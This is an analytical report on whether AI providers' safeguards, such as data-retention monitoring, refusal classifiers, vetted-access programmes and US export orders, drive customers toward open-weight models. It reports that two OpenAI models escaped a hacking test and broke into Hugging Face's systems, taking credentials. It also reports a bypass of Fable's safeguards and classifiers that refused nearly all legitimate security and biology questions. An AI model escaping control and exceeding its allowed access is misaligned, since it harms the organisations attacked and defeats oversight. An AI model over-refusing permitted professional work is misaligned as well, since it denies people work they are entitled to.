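OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, divides the work in much the same way:

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud reseller | the customer | the customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | the customer and Anthropic | the customer and OpenAI |
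| Whose staff can read flagged conversations | Anthropic's approved reviewers | the customer's | the customer's |

Under EFS on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stay on its systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, expects those fees to be negligible. For some customers, the larger expense may be paying staff to investigate alerts.

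Moving the data also makes it harder for Anthropic to investigate misuse. A bank has good reason to look into an alert about its own employee, but if the customer itself is the attacker, Anthropic has only the alert, because the customer controls the evidence. Limiting the system to eligible organisations reduces this risk. In September, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the June rule would still apply to non-enterprise subscribers.

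The same companies that rejected the June rule helped design EFS, which monitors them for the same kinds of misuse. This shows that much of the rule's commercial cost came from who held the data and who could read it. Anthropic could therefore remove most of the objection without giving up cross-request monitoring, though this took some engineering work and left it with less visibility into what its customers were doing.

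### What Anthropic has admitted

Anthropic's October prospectus also discussed data retention. thezvi places the discussion on page 49 but does not quote it. This is evidence that Anthropic disclosed the problem to investors, but not that it admitted losing customers to other providers. The safety warning quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* is about slower technical progress, not lost customers.

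The August risk report therefore remains Anthropic's plainest statement on the subject, but it is a forecast. It shows that Anthropic expected to lose business because of the data retention rule and adopted the rule anyway. It includes no estimate of how many customers or how much money Anthropic would lose.

Anthropic's totals are too large to reveal the loss. The Indian Express reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that for every $100 customers had spent a year earlier, the same group now spent about $900, even counting those who left or cut back. If that group would have spent $950 without the 30-day rule, the rule would have cost Anthropic $50, half of what the group spent a year earlier, and the published figure would still look excellent. The measure also leaves out companies that never became customers.

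Levie correctly predicted the reversal, but his explanation for it remains unproven. Anthropic attributed the reversal to customer feedback, which could mean lost sales, threats to leave or complaints from customers who would have stayed.

### Where the customers went

A hospital that rejected the June rule had three main alternatives. It could use an older or smaller Claude model under zero retention, buy from another closed provider that offered zero retention, or run an open-weight model on its own servers.

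Choosing Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 would halve the hospital's bill for the same number of tokens. With either of the other choices, Anthropic would earn nothing from the hospital. Only the last choice fits premise 6, that customers leave for open-weight models.

Microsoft's staff kept access to other Claude models, and the company told them to use Microsoft's own alternatives, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. They were unlikely to switch to DeepSeek. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* notes that Microsoft doesn't allow employees to use DeepSeek, partly because of worries about data.

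Three more companies appeared in a September report by the technology publication The Information, which Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears* summarised:

| Company | Reported response | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks | its own Nemotron models |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor | barred Anthropic's commercial model from proprietary cybersecurity work | not reported |
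| Palantir, a data analysis company | demanded irrevocable zero retention before offering the models in its software | still negotiating |

Nvidia comes closest to supporting premise 6, because it publishes Nemotron's weights. But Nvidia is an American company using a model it built itself, which few other customers could do. No Chinese developer gained from its choice. The report relied on people familiar with the matter, and none of the companies immediately responded to Reuters.

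Palantir's demand for an irrevocable promise also suggests a concern that EFS may not remove. Anthropic had overridden zero-retention agreements once, so customers had reason to wonder whether it would do so again with a later model, a risk they would not face with downloaded weights.

Security specialists disagreed about which alternative was most likely. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that organisations insisting on zero retention would probably get stuck on older models. Strand recommended running open-weight models locally for the most sensitive work, as his own firm does. Router data fit Swift's view a little better. Opus 5 was the most common choice of teams leaving Fable 5 in August, and Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic had exempted its latest Opus model from the rule. But Opus 5 had other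 attractions, and the data exclude any bank that moved its work to its own servers.

The named cases therefore give premise 6 little support. Customers mostly kept Claude for less sensitive work, used something of their own or bargained for better terms. But these customers are all large companies with unusual power to negotiate, and a small law firm that switched to GLM-5.2 on its own server in July would probably not have made the news.

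### Privacy without any safeguard

Such a law firm might have left even if Anthropic had never introduced the rule. A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't send its prompts to anyone else. Under zero retention, Anthropic still has to process the text before discarding it, and some organisations won't allow confidential material to leave their buildings. Their spending doesn't belong in L, the revenue lost to the safeguard, because no change to the retention rule would have kept them as customers.

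Renting an open-weight model doesn't give the same protection, because the hosting company receives the prompts. The customer has to check that company's retention terms, just as it would Anthropic's. Closed providers may also come closer to offering that protection themselves. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them.

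## Security and biology professionals as the test case

Fable's classifiers obstruct security and biology professionals most, so these professionals have the most reason to leave closed models. If premise 5 (the obstructed customers are worth enough to matter) and premise 6 (they go to open-weight models) hold for any group, they should hold for this one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open-weight models. The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, such as access keys. Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and wanted to use AI models to work out what the agent had done.

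Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the team first sent this material, which was full of real attack commands, to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. According to SANS, the intruder was two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking skills.

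Hugging Face mentioned that using GLM-5.2 also kept attacker data and credentials inside its own environment. But it had tried the hosted models first, so it was evidently willing to send them the data, and it switched because of the blocks. Few other published cases show as clearly that a safeguard led a customer to move work from a closed model to a Chinese open-weight one.

The closed providers probably lost only a tiny sale. If each event took up 2,000 tokens and the models read the whole log ten times, the work would have used 340 million input tokens, which would have cost $1,700 at the price of Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai earned nothing from the work because Hugging Face ran the downloaded weights itself. A closed provider loses serious money from an incident like this only if the customer also moves its other work or other companies follow its example.

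Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing feedback with the providers. It did not name the providers, so outsiders cannot check which models refused or whether another closed model would have completed the work.

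Others drew broader conclusions. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before the attack. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do just makes the United States less competitive.

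### Other reports of refusals

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who co-founded Coursera, describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). His team asked for a routine security review of OpenWorker, its own open-source agent. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to hand the job to a weaker model. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped possible lines of attack and then refused to go further. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

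Ng's case supports premise 6 in a way that the Hugging Face incident does not, because Ng names two competing closed providers that both hindered his team's review, which made an open-weight model the obvious next choice. But Ng campaigns for open models, and his team used OpenWorker itself to run the review, so the story also advertises his product. He did not report how many flaws the open-weight models found, or whether Opus 4.8 would have done the job if the team had accepted the fallback. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026), he also accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests.

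Security researchers had been complaining since Fable's launch. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that even a request to write secure code led to a downgrade. He suspected that any word associated with cybersecurity set off the classifiers, but he was guessing from outside Anthropic within a day of the launch. He did not say that he had moved to another provider. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* later reported that the limits were hindering both network defenders and offensive researchers, who look for ways to break into systems so that owners can fix them.

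Independent tests by the company Vals AI confirmed the obstruction. Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. This is good evidence for premise 4, that safeguards reduce the value of closed models to some customers, but it doesn't show what those customers did next.

Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, calls the extra friction for defenders a "safety penalty" and advises companies to track how often models refuse their requests. But it considers building and running frontier-class models unrealistic for most security teams. Such a team could rent an open-weight model instead, though the hosting company would receive the team's data about an attack.

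Only Hugging Face and Ng's team reported moving work to an open-weight model, and neither said it had closed its accounts with American providers. Two cases, both involving prominent supporters of open models, cannot show how often ordinary security teams move work to such models.

### What these customers could be worth

Testing premise 5 properly would require a survey of security and biology professionals or a record of their spending, and nobody appears to have published either. The router and payment data that show the growth of open-weight models do not identify these customers separately.

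Figures for Fable 5 do allow a rough estimate of how much spending the classifiers touched. They flagged fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, and a month later Fable accounted for 11% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's models. If flagged sessions cost as much as others, and if Ramp's customers were typical, the share of Anthropic's revenue that came from flagged sessions was at most:

5% × 11% ≈ 0.55%

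That share of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is about $93 million. Many flagged customers accepted an answer from Opus and paid for it, so the $93 million is not a loss. If 25% of this spending had moved to other providers, Anthropic would have lost about $23 million that quarter.

The real amount at stake could be several times larger. A customer who gets tired of blocked security questions may also move its other work, security agents can run up large bills in a single session, and Opus also has cybersecurity safeguards. The estimate also leaves out customers who never signed up because of the classifiers. But even if it is ten times too low, losing 25% of the spending would cost Anthropic about $233 million per quarter, or 1.4% of its revenue. That would justify building a programme to keep these customers, but it wouldn't explain much of the slowdown in Anthropic's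 growth.

### How trusted access works

Anthropic's programmes for vetted customers began with Project Glasswing in April 2026, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. Fortune (2026) reported that in the few weeks before the launch, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system.

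About 40 organisations had access at first. By early June, Anthropic had expanded access to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries, TechCrunch reported. Anthropic looked for partners whose security matters to many people, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million. A self-employed researcher or a small security company could hardly meet that standard. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argued that fifty well-chosen companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community, and that specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems needed access too.

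OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with automated identity checks for individuals, and added higher tiers in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). TestingCatalog reported that the expansion was meant to open the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI showed the effect of approval by asking GPT-5.5, with and without it, for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Without approval, the user got either a warning that the chat had been flagged or a refusal with an offer to help detect the flaw. With approval, the model built the demonstration.

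OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Trusted Access and divides it into two tiers. Adults and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals in work such as incident response and malware analysis, but only on certain models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra only for members of Daybreak Red, which is limited to organisations and also includes the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber. Since 1 September, every Daybreak user has needed a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

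Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program that customers can apply to join. In July it covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so a professional who passed the vetting still couldn't use Mythos. Since October it has included recent Mythos models and has had three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
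| Defense Access | incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | organisations and individuals | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | organisations, for up to 75 users | two weeks, but now taking longer |
| Specialized Access | high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids | organisations, for up to 25 users | none |

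An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid Claude plan and a government identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires background checks and proof of experience. A small testing firm with no industry accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

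These conditions exclude some people with legitimate work. A freelance penetration tester can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing, and a firm founded six months ago may not qualify for Red Team Access. Approval also covers only a company's own systems at first. A firm that tests other companies' systems needs Red Team Access and then a second approval for client work. The second approval takes about a week, so the firm would wait about three weeks in total even if Anthropic met its target times for both approvals. Companies cannot yet get approval for security products in which customers write their own prompts to the model.

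Data retention was another obstacle. In the spring, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, listed organisations with zero data retention as ineligible. By July, they could join by setting up a separate workspace where Anthropic kept the data. Organisations exempt from the retention rule for Fable or Mythos can now join with zero retention in place, but all others must still let Anthropic keep the data.

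### Whether vetting wins security customers back

Vetting should suit planned work best. A company that wants to search its software for unknown flaws can apply weeks in advance, and it has good reason to, because open-weight models are further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in most fields. Demand is slowing Anthropic's Red Team reviews, which suggests that many professionals would rather wait for a closed model than use an open-weight one.

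Some security software companies, including Mondoo and Cycode, have announced that Anthropic admitted them to its programme, presumably to impress customers. Neither company disclosed in its announcement how much it spends on Claude, or whether it would have left without approval.

Many customers may not need to be vetted themselves. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build OpenAI's cybersecurity models into their own products, it-daily reported, so a small business could benefit from them through its existing security supplier. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. Customers can also use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws without special approval. A team in Ng's position would therefore have had more closed options in September than his team had in July.

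Emergencies are harder to deal with. In July, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. A company that discovered an attack on a Friday evening and applied at once might have had to wait until Tuesday evening. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, so approval could have arrived as it ended. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that it had brought the company into its trusted access programme.

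*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post from the technology integrator WWT, recommends that every company that defends software have at least one verified account ready before an incident, and reports that some applicants got approval within a business day. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack, doesn't think that is enough. He wrote for SANS that an exception process doesn't count as a fallback, but a tested model does.

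Lee has a point, because approval doesn't guarantee that a model will answer. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block permitted work, and OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even with Daybreak Red. On many products an administrator must also turn on the new access, which is easy to overlook until an attack begins. A company that can afford the hardware would be wise to have both a verified account and a downloaded model. The closed provider would lose little, since the company would use the downloaded model mainly in emergencies.

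Open-weight models may also become less useful for offensive work. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, much as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Since some of these developers also improved their models' defensive skills, penetration testers have more to lose than incident responders. Anyone who has already downloaded an older model such as GLM-5.2 can keep using it.

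Analysts disagree about how closed providers should respond. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, argued in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. He expects this gap to widen as open models improve. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, agrees that the safeguards give competitors an opportunity, but wants providers to control who gets which capabilities instead of refusing everyone or removing the safeguards.

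Some evidence supports Olejnik's view of attackers. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The Hugging Face attack is a weaker example than it first seemed, because it came from an OpenAI test that had gone wrong and not from a criminal using an unrestricted model.

Removing the safeguards for everyone would also help attackers. If closed models are six to seven months ahead in cybersecurity, attackers would gain abilities months before open-weight models offered them. Kothari's proposal avoids much of this risk, and Anthropic's three tiers resemble what he described. But a provider that vets its customers will always turn away some legitimate ones or take too long to approve them, and Olejnik's objection still applies to those customers. Providers that vet can most easily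 win back established companies with planned work. Freelancers, new firms and companies already under attack have more reason to use an open-weight model.

### Biology and drug research

Biologists had at least as much reason to complain. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic was promoting Fable 5 for drug discovery, even though the model's safeguards sent biology questions to an older model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable before launch, about 8% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, and most of those were science questions.

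Claims that biologists are moving to Chinese models because of this rest on weak evidence, with no usage data, spending figures or documented case comparable to Hugging Face's. Some may have moved anyway, since drug companies rarely discuss their research tools and a laboratory running Kimi on its own servers would not appear in router data. But premise 6 has much less support in biology than in security.

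One reason may be that biologists can usually wait. A security team under attack needs an answer within hours, while a drug takes years to develop, so a few weeks of vetting would delay a project only slightly. Biologists also had a closed alternative before Fable existed. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research, in April 2026. It opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

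OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Rosalind Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. Rosalind Research gives a smaller group of organisations stronger models with different biological safeguards, and requires a separate review. Companies need a business or enterprise agreement with OpenAI and cannot build GPT-Rosalind into products for their own customers. University laboratories in the United States can apply through an academic plan, but those elsewhere have no obvious way to get access unless their university has an agreement with OpenAI.

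OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets organisations that don't need a specialised model apply to use the company's ordinary models for biology with fewer restrictions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. None of these pages promises applicants a decision by a particular date.

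Anthropic was slower to offer an alternative. In late August, it offered scientists in all fields 10,000 one-year seats on a Claude subscription, free for standard use and $15 a month for five times as much. Only academic and nonprofit institutions qualified. The offer made Claude cheaper for biology and chemistry researchers, but they were still limited to Opus models and could not use the stronger model.

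In September, Anthropic announced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets approved professionals use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research. It had developed the programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants, but Mythos 5.1 was then available only to selected organisations in the United States. Members of the Cyber Verification Program are still subject to the biology safeguards.

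Access to Mythos could be worth waiting for. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs, and had outside laboratories test the designs. Nearly 50% worked, compared with 10% to 15% in typical protein design. At those rates, a company would have to test about 20 designs to get ten working proteins, instead of 67 to 100. Anthropic published no comparison with Kimi or GLM, so it is unclear how much a company would give up by using an open-weight model to run the same design software.

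Anthropic bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock and has built its own biology laboratory, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said the company saw biology as by far its biggest opportunity to benefit the world. If drug research becomes as important to Anthropic as these investments imply, the future sales it misses because of its biology safeguards could eventually cost it far more than the customers it has already lost.

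## When governments restrict either kind of model

Anthropic can loosen a classifier or approve applicants faster when it sees customers leaving. It had no such choice on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered it to block foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took both models offline for everyone.

A cut-off like this pushes customers in the same direction as an overcautious classifier, and people often blame the two together. But sales lost to a government order don't count towards L, the revenue lost because of a safeguard. If Anthropic changed the classifier, a toxicologist who left because Fable won't discuss toxins might return, but a French bank that left because Washington could switch Fable off would have no reason to.

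### The order of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

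The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the models' launch, and took effect immediately. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed on sale. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the government wanted to block Americans too and used export controls as the legal tool to bring about the full shutdown (Stokel-Walker, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, 2026).

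The government issued the order because researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same material and found that several, including Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K2.7, could do everything that Fable had done in the report. If that is right, the order withdrew a closed model over an ability that a Chinese model anyone could download already had. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but outside security specialists reached the same conclusion.

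Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, made that argument in an open letter to the government on Sunday 14 June. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported more than 40 signatures by that evening, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* later reported nearly 150. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and Zoom's head of security. They argued that the reported behaviour was ordinary defensive work, that the order took the best tools away from defenders, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

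The letter also criticized Fable's own protections as "aggressive", but asked only that the government lift its restrictions. SC Media reported objections from two other security specialists. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security startup, thought the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders could not get Mythos anyway, because Anthropic gave it only to chosen partners. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order too, but accused some signatories of playing down dangers they had previously stressed.

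Z.ai responded before the letter writers did. Its co-founder, Jie Tang, called the restriction "deeply regrettable" and announced that GLM-5.2 would go to its first users at 5:21, apparently a joke about the time on Anthropic's statement. Thorbecke reports in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Z.ai's shares rose sharply on the Monday. The order was only a day old, so Z.ai almost certainly hadn't built the model in response to it, but it timed and pitched the release well.

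### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do: look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and later models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan adds that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

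Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it interfered with harmless debugging after the relaunch. Any sales Anthropic lost to these false positives count toward L, even though Anthropic trained the classifier because of government pressure.

The episode also gave every closed provider a commercial reason to block more than its customers would like. A false positive loses part of the value of one task, but a safeguard failure that leads a government to withdraw the model could lose the provider all of that model's revenue for weeks. The commercial gap excludes this benefit of stricter blocking because it assumes that safeguards don't affect whether the model stays available.

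OpenAI also faced restrictions when it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected to stagger the launch but not to need government approval for each customer. After more government testing, OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had cleared the launch, saying that companies need no such permission and that the June executive order rules out compulsory licensing. Whether or not permission was legally required, buyers outside the first group had to wait 13 days for GPT-5.6.

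### What the order did to demand

Use of Chinese models rose sharply around this time. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway more than doubled between April and June. Dawn linked the growing interest in them to the American restrictions, and reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. But most of those months came before the order, so much of the fall must have had other causes.

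There were plenty of other causes in the same weeks. DeepSeek had announced in May that a 75% discount on its latest model would be permanent. GLM-5.2 was also a better product than its predecessors. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert called it the first open-weight model that feels right as a general agent in coding tools. He would presumably have recommended it even if Fable had been on sale. Still, he thought its spread during Fable's absence was "a severe economic dagger", because it gave Z.ai time to win ordinary work from the American companies.

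The open-weight share kept rising through August, after Fable had returned, which suggests that the order was not the main cause. If customers had moved mostly because they couldn't get Fable, the share should have levelled off or fallen in July. The order could have had a lasting effect by making buyers distrust closed models in general, but then it is odd that Anthropic, whose model had been unavailable, gained share of spending on the gateway in July.

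A rough estimate of Anthropic's direct loss is possible. Its second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion works out at about $127 million a day. Suppose Fable would have brought in 11% of that, its share of Anthropic's sales to Ramp's customers a month after launch. Over 18 days, the revenue at stake was:

$127 million × 11% × 18 ≈ $250 million

Most customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which cost half as much per token and which they had been using a few days earlier. If they all did, Anthropic lost about $125 million and Z.ai gained nothing. That loss is still several times the $23 million a quarter that Fable's classifiers might cost in the earlier illustration. Both figures rest on assumptions, but a short government cut-off could plausibly have cost more than months of false positives.

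A cleaner test would compare two groups of customers over the same weeks. One group would consist of teams that had started using Fable before 12 June. The other would be similar teams that used only Opus. Both groups saw the same DeepSeek prices and the same GLM-5.2 release, so these should affect them about equally. Suppose that open-weight models' share of spending rose from 10% to 22% among the Fable teams and from 10% to 18% among the others:

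effect of losing Fable = (22% − 10%) − (18% − 10%) = 4 percentage points

The Fable teams' figures alone would have suggested an effect three times as large. The method would understate the effect if the order also frightened the Opus teams. Comparing foreign customers with American ones would help, since only the foreign customers had reason to think a future order would target them. Fable had been on sale for just three days, so the test would need daily records and many teams.

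The same records could help to separate the effects of the order from those of the safeguards. Every team could use Fable again from 1 July, but its classifier now interfered with debugging much more than with tasks such as writing reports. If debugging teams came back less often than report writers, the classifier would be the likely reason. If both groups stayed away equally, fear of another cut-off would be a more plausible explanation. OpenRouter and Vercel probably hold the data for this comparison, but neither appears to have published one.

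European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch", and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged his country to build its own AI and diversify. Governments that act on these concerns could buy from a European developer such as Mistral instead of a Chinese one. These speeches were also made within days of the order, so they are weak evidence of what anyone later bought.

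### American restrictions on Chinese models

Customers who moved to Chinese models to avoid US government control are still partly subject to it. The Commerce Department, the US Navy and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia had already banned DeepSeek from government devices. In an order dated 24 July and made public on 19 October, the Department of Homeland Security told all civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models. National security systems come under separate rules.

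Most of the department's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which stores users' data in China, where the government can demand it. Those reasons don't apply to an agency that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers. The department also said the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that the order names no other Chinese developer, so an agency barred from DeepSeek could in principle have turned to Kimi or GLM.

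Wider measures came under discussion in July, after Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would investigate whether Chinese developers had stolen intellectual property, by which American officials mainly meant training on American models' answers. The Business Times reported that he raised the possibility of financial sanctions and adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, indicated to journalists that he did not favour a ban on Chinese models, saying that "having more models is a good thing". He stopped short of opposing a ban outright, but his position is more credible because OpenAI would be among the first to gain customers from one.

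A general ban would be hard to enforce and perhaps unconstitutional. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, thinks prohibiting files anyone can find online could violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. He and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security think discouraging government suppliers from using the models would be more workable.

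The Republican chairmen of two House committees called for restrictions on Chinese models in a report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids, and stopping the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. The report also calls for a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

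These are recommendations, and no law yet requires a private company to stop using Kimi for its own business. But the investigation may already have influenced Cursor, which, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which had bought Cursor in August, develops the Grok models, so Cursor also had a commercial reason to stop building on Moonshot's models.

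The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops Cursor, and asked why they used Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three named performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Cost was a major reason, since American models were priced at up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of closed models with the "full flexibility" of open-weight ones. Uren discusses this flexibility in connection with adapting models to a company's own data, though it could also include freedom from a provider's safeguards. The companies' answers suggest that price and control mattered more to them than avoiding refusals, but three companies are a small sample, and none works mainly in security or biology.

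Uren finds the report vague about the dangers. It warns that ordinary security checks might miss problems in Chinese models, but he thinks this is true of any AI system. He also notes that it compares API prices without estimating what companies pay to run open-weight models themselves. He agrees with its call for an American alternative, because without one, companies will keep choosing Chinese models.

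### Beijing's limits on exports

China could also restrict the supply of its own models. In June, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access, according to a Reuters report that Knobloch summarises in *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*. The Financial Times then reported that one option was to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models but still let them use those models online, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

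On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban some exports, such as AI that writes malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure, and require a licence for others. A large model would need a licence if its developer had trained it on "important data", which Beijing defines broadly, and it either had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked in the world's top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of that size.

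Under the draft, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps without an export licence, but transferring the technology abroad or installing it on foreign servers would count as an export. Beijing would therefore control the kind of access that attracted people after Fable disappeared, while leaving alone hosted access, which a government can cut off quickly.

It is unclear how strict the rules will be. The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. But developers already have to register exports of the listed technologies. In *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list, and thinks Beijing is collecting information before deciding what to license. Akin's *New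 Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of registration as unsettled on 20 November, five days after public comments closed.

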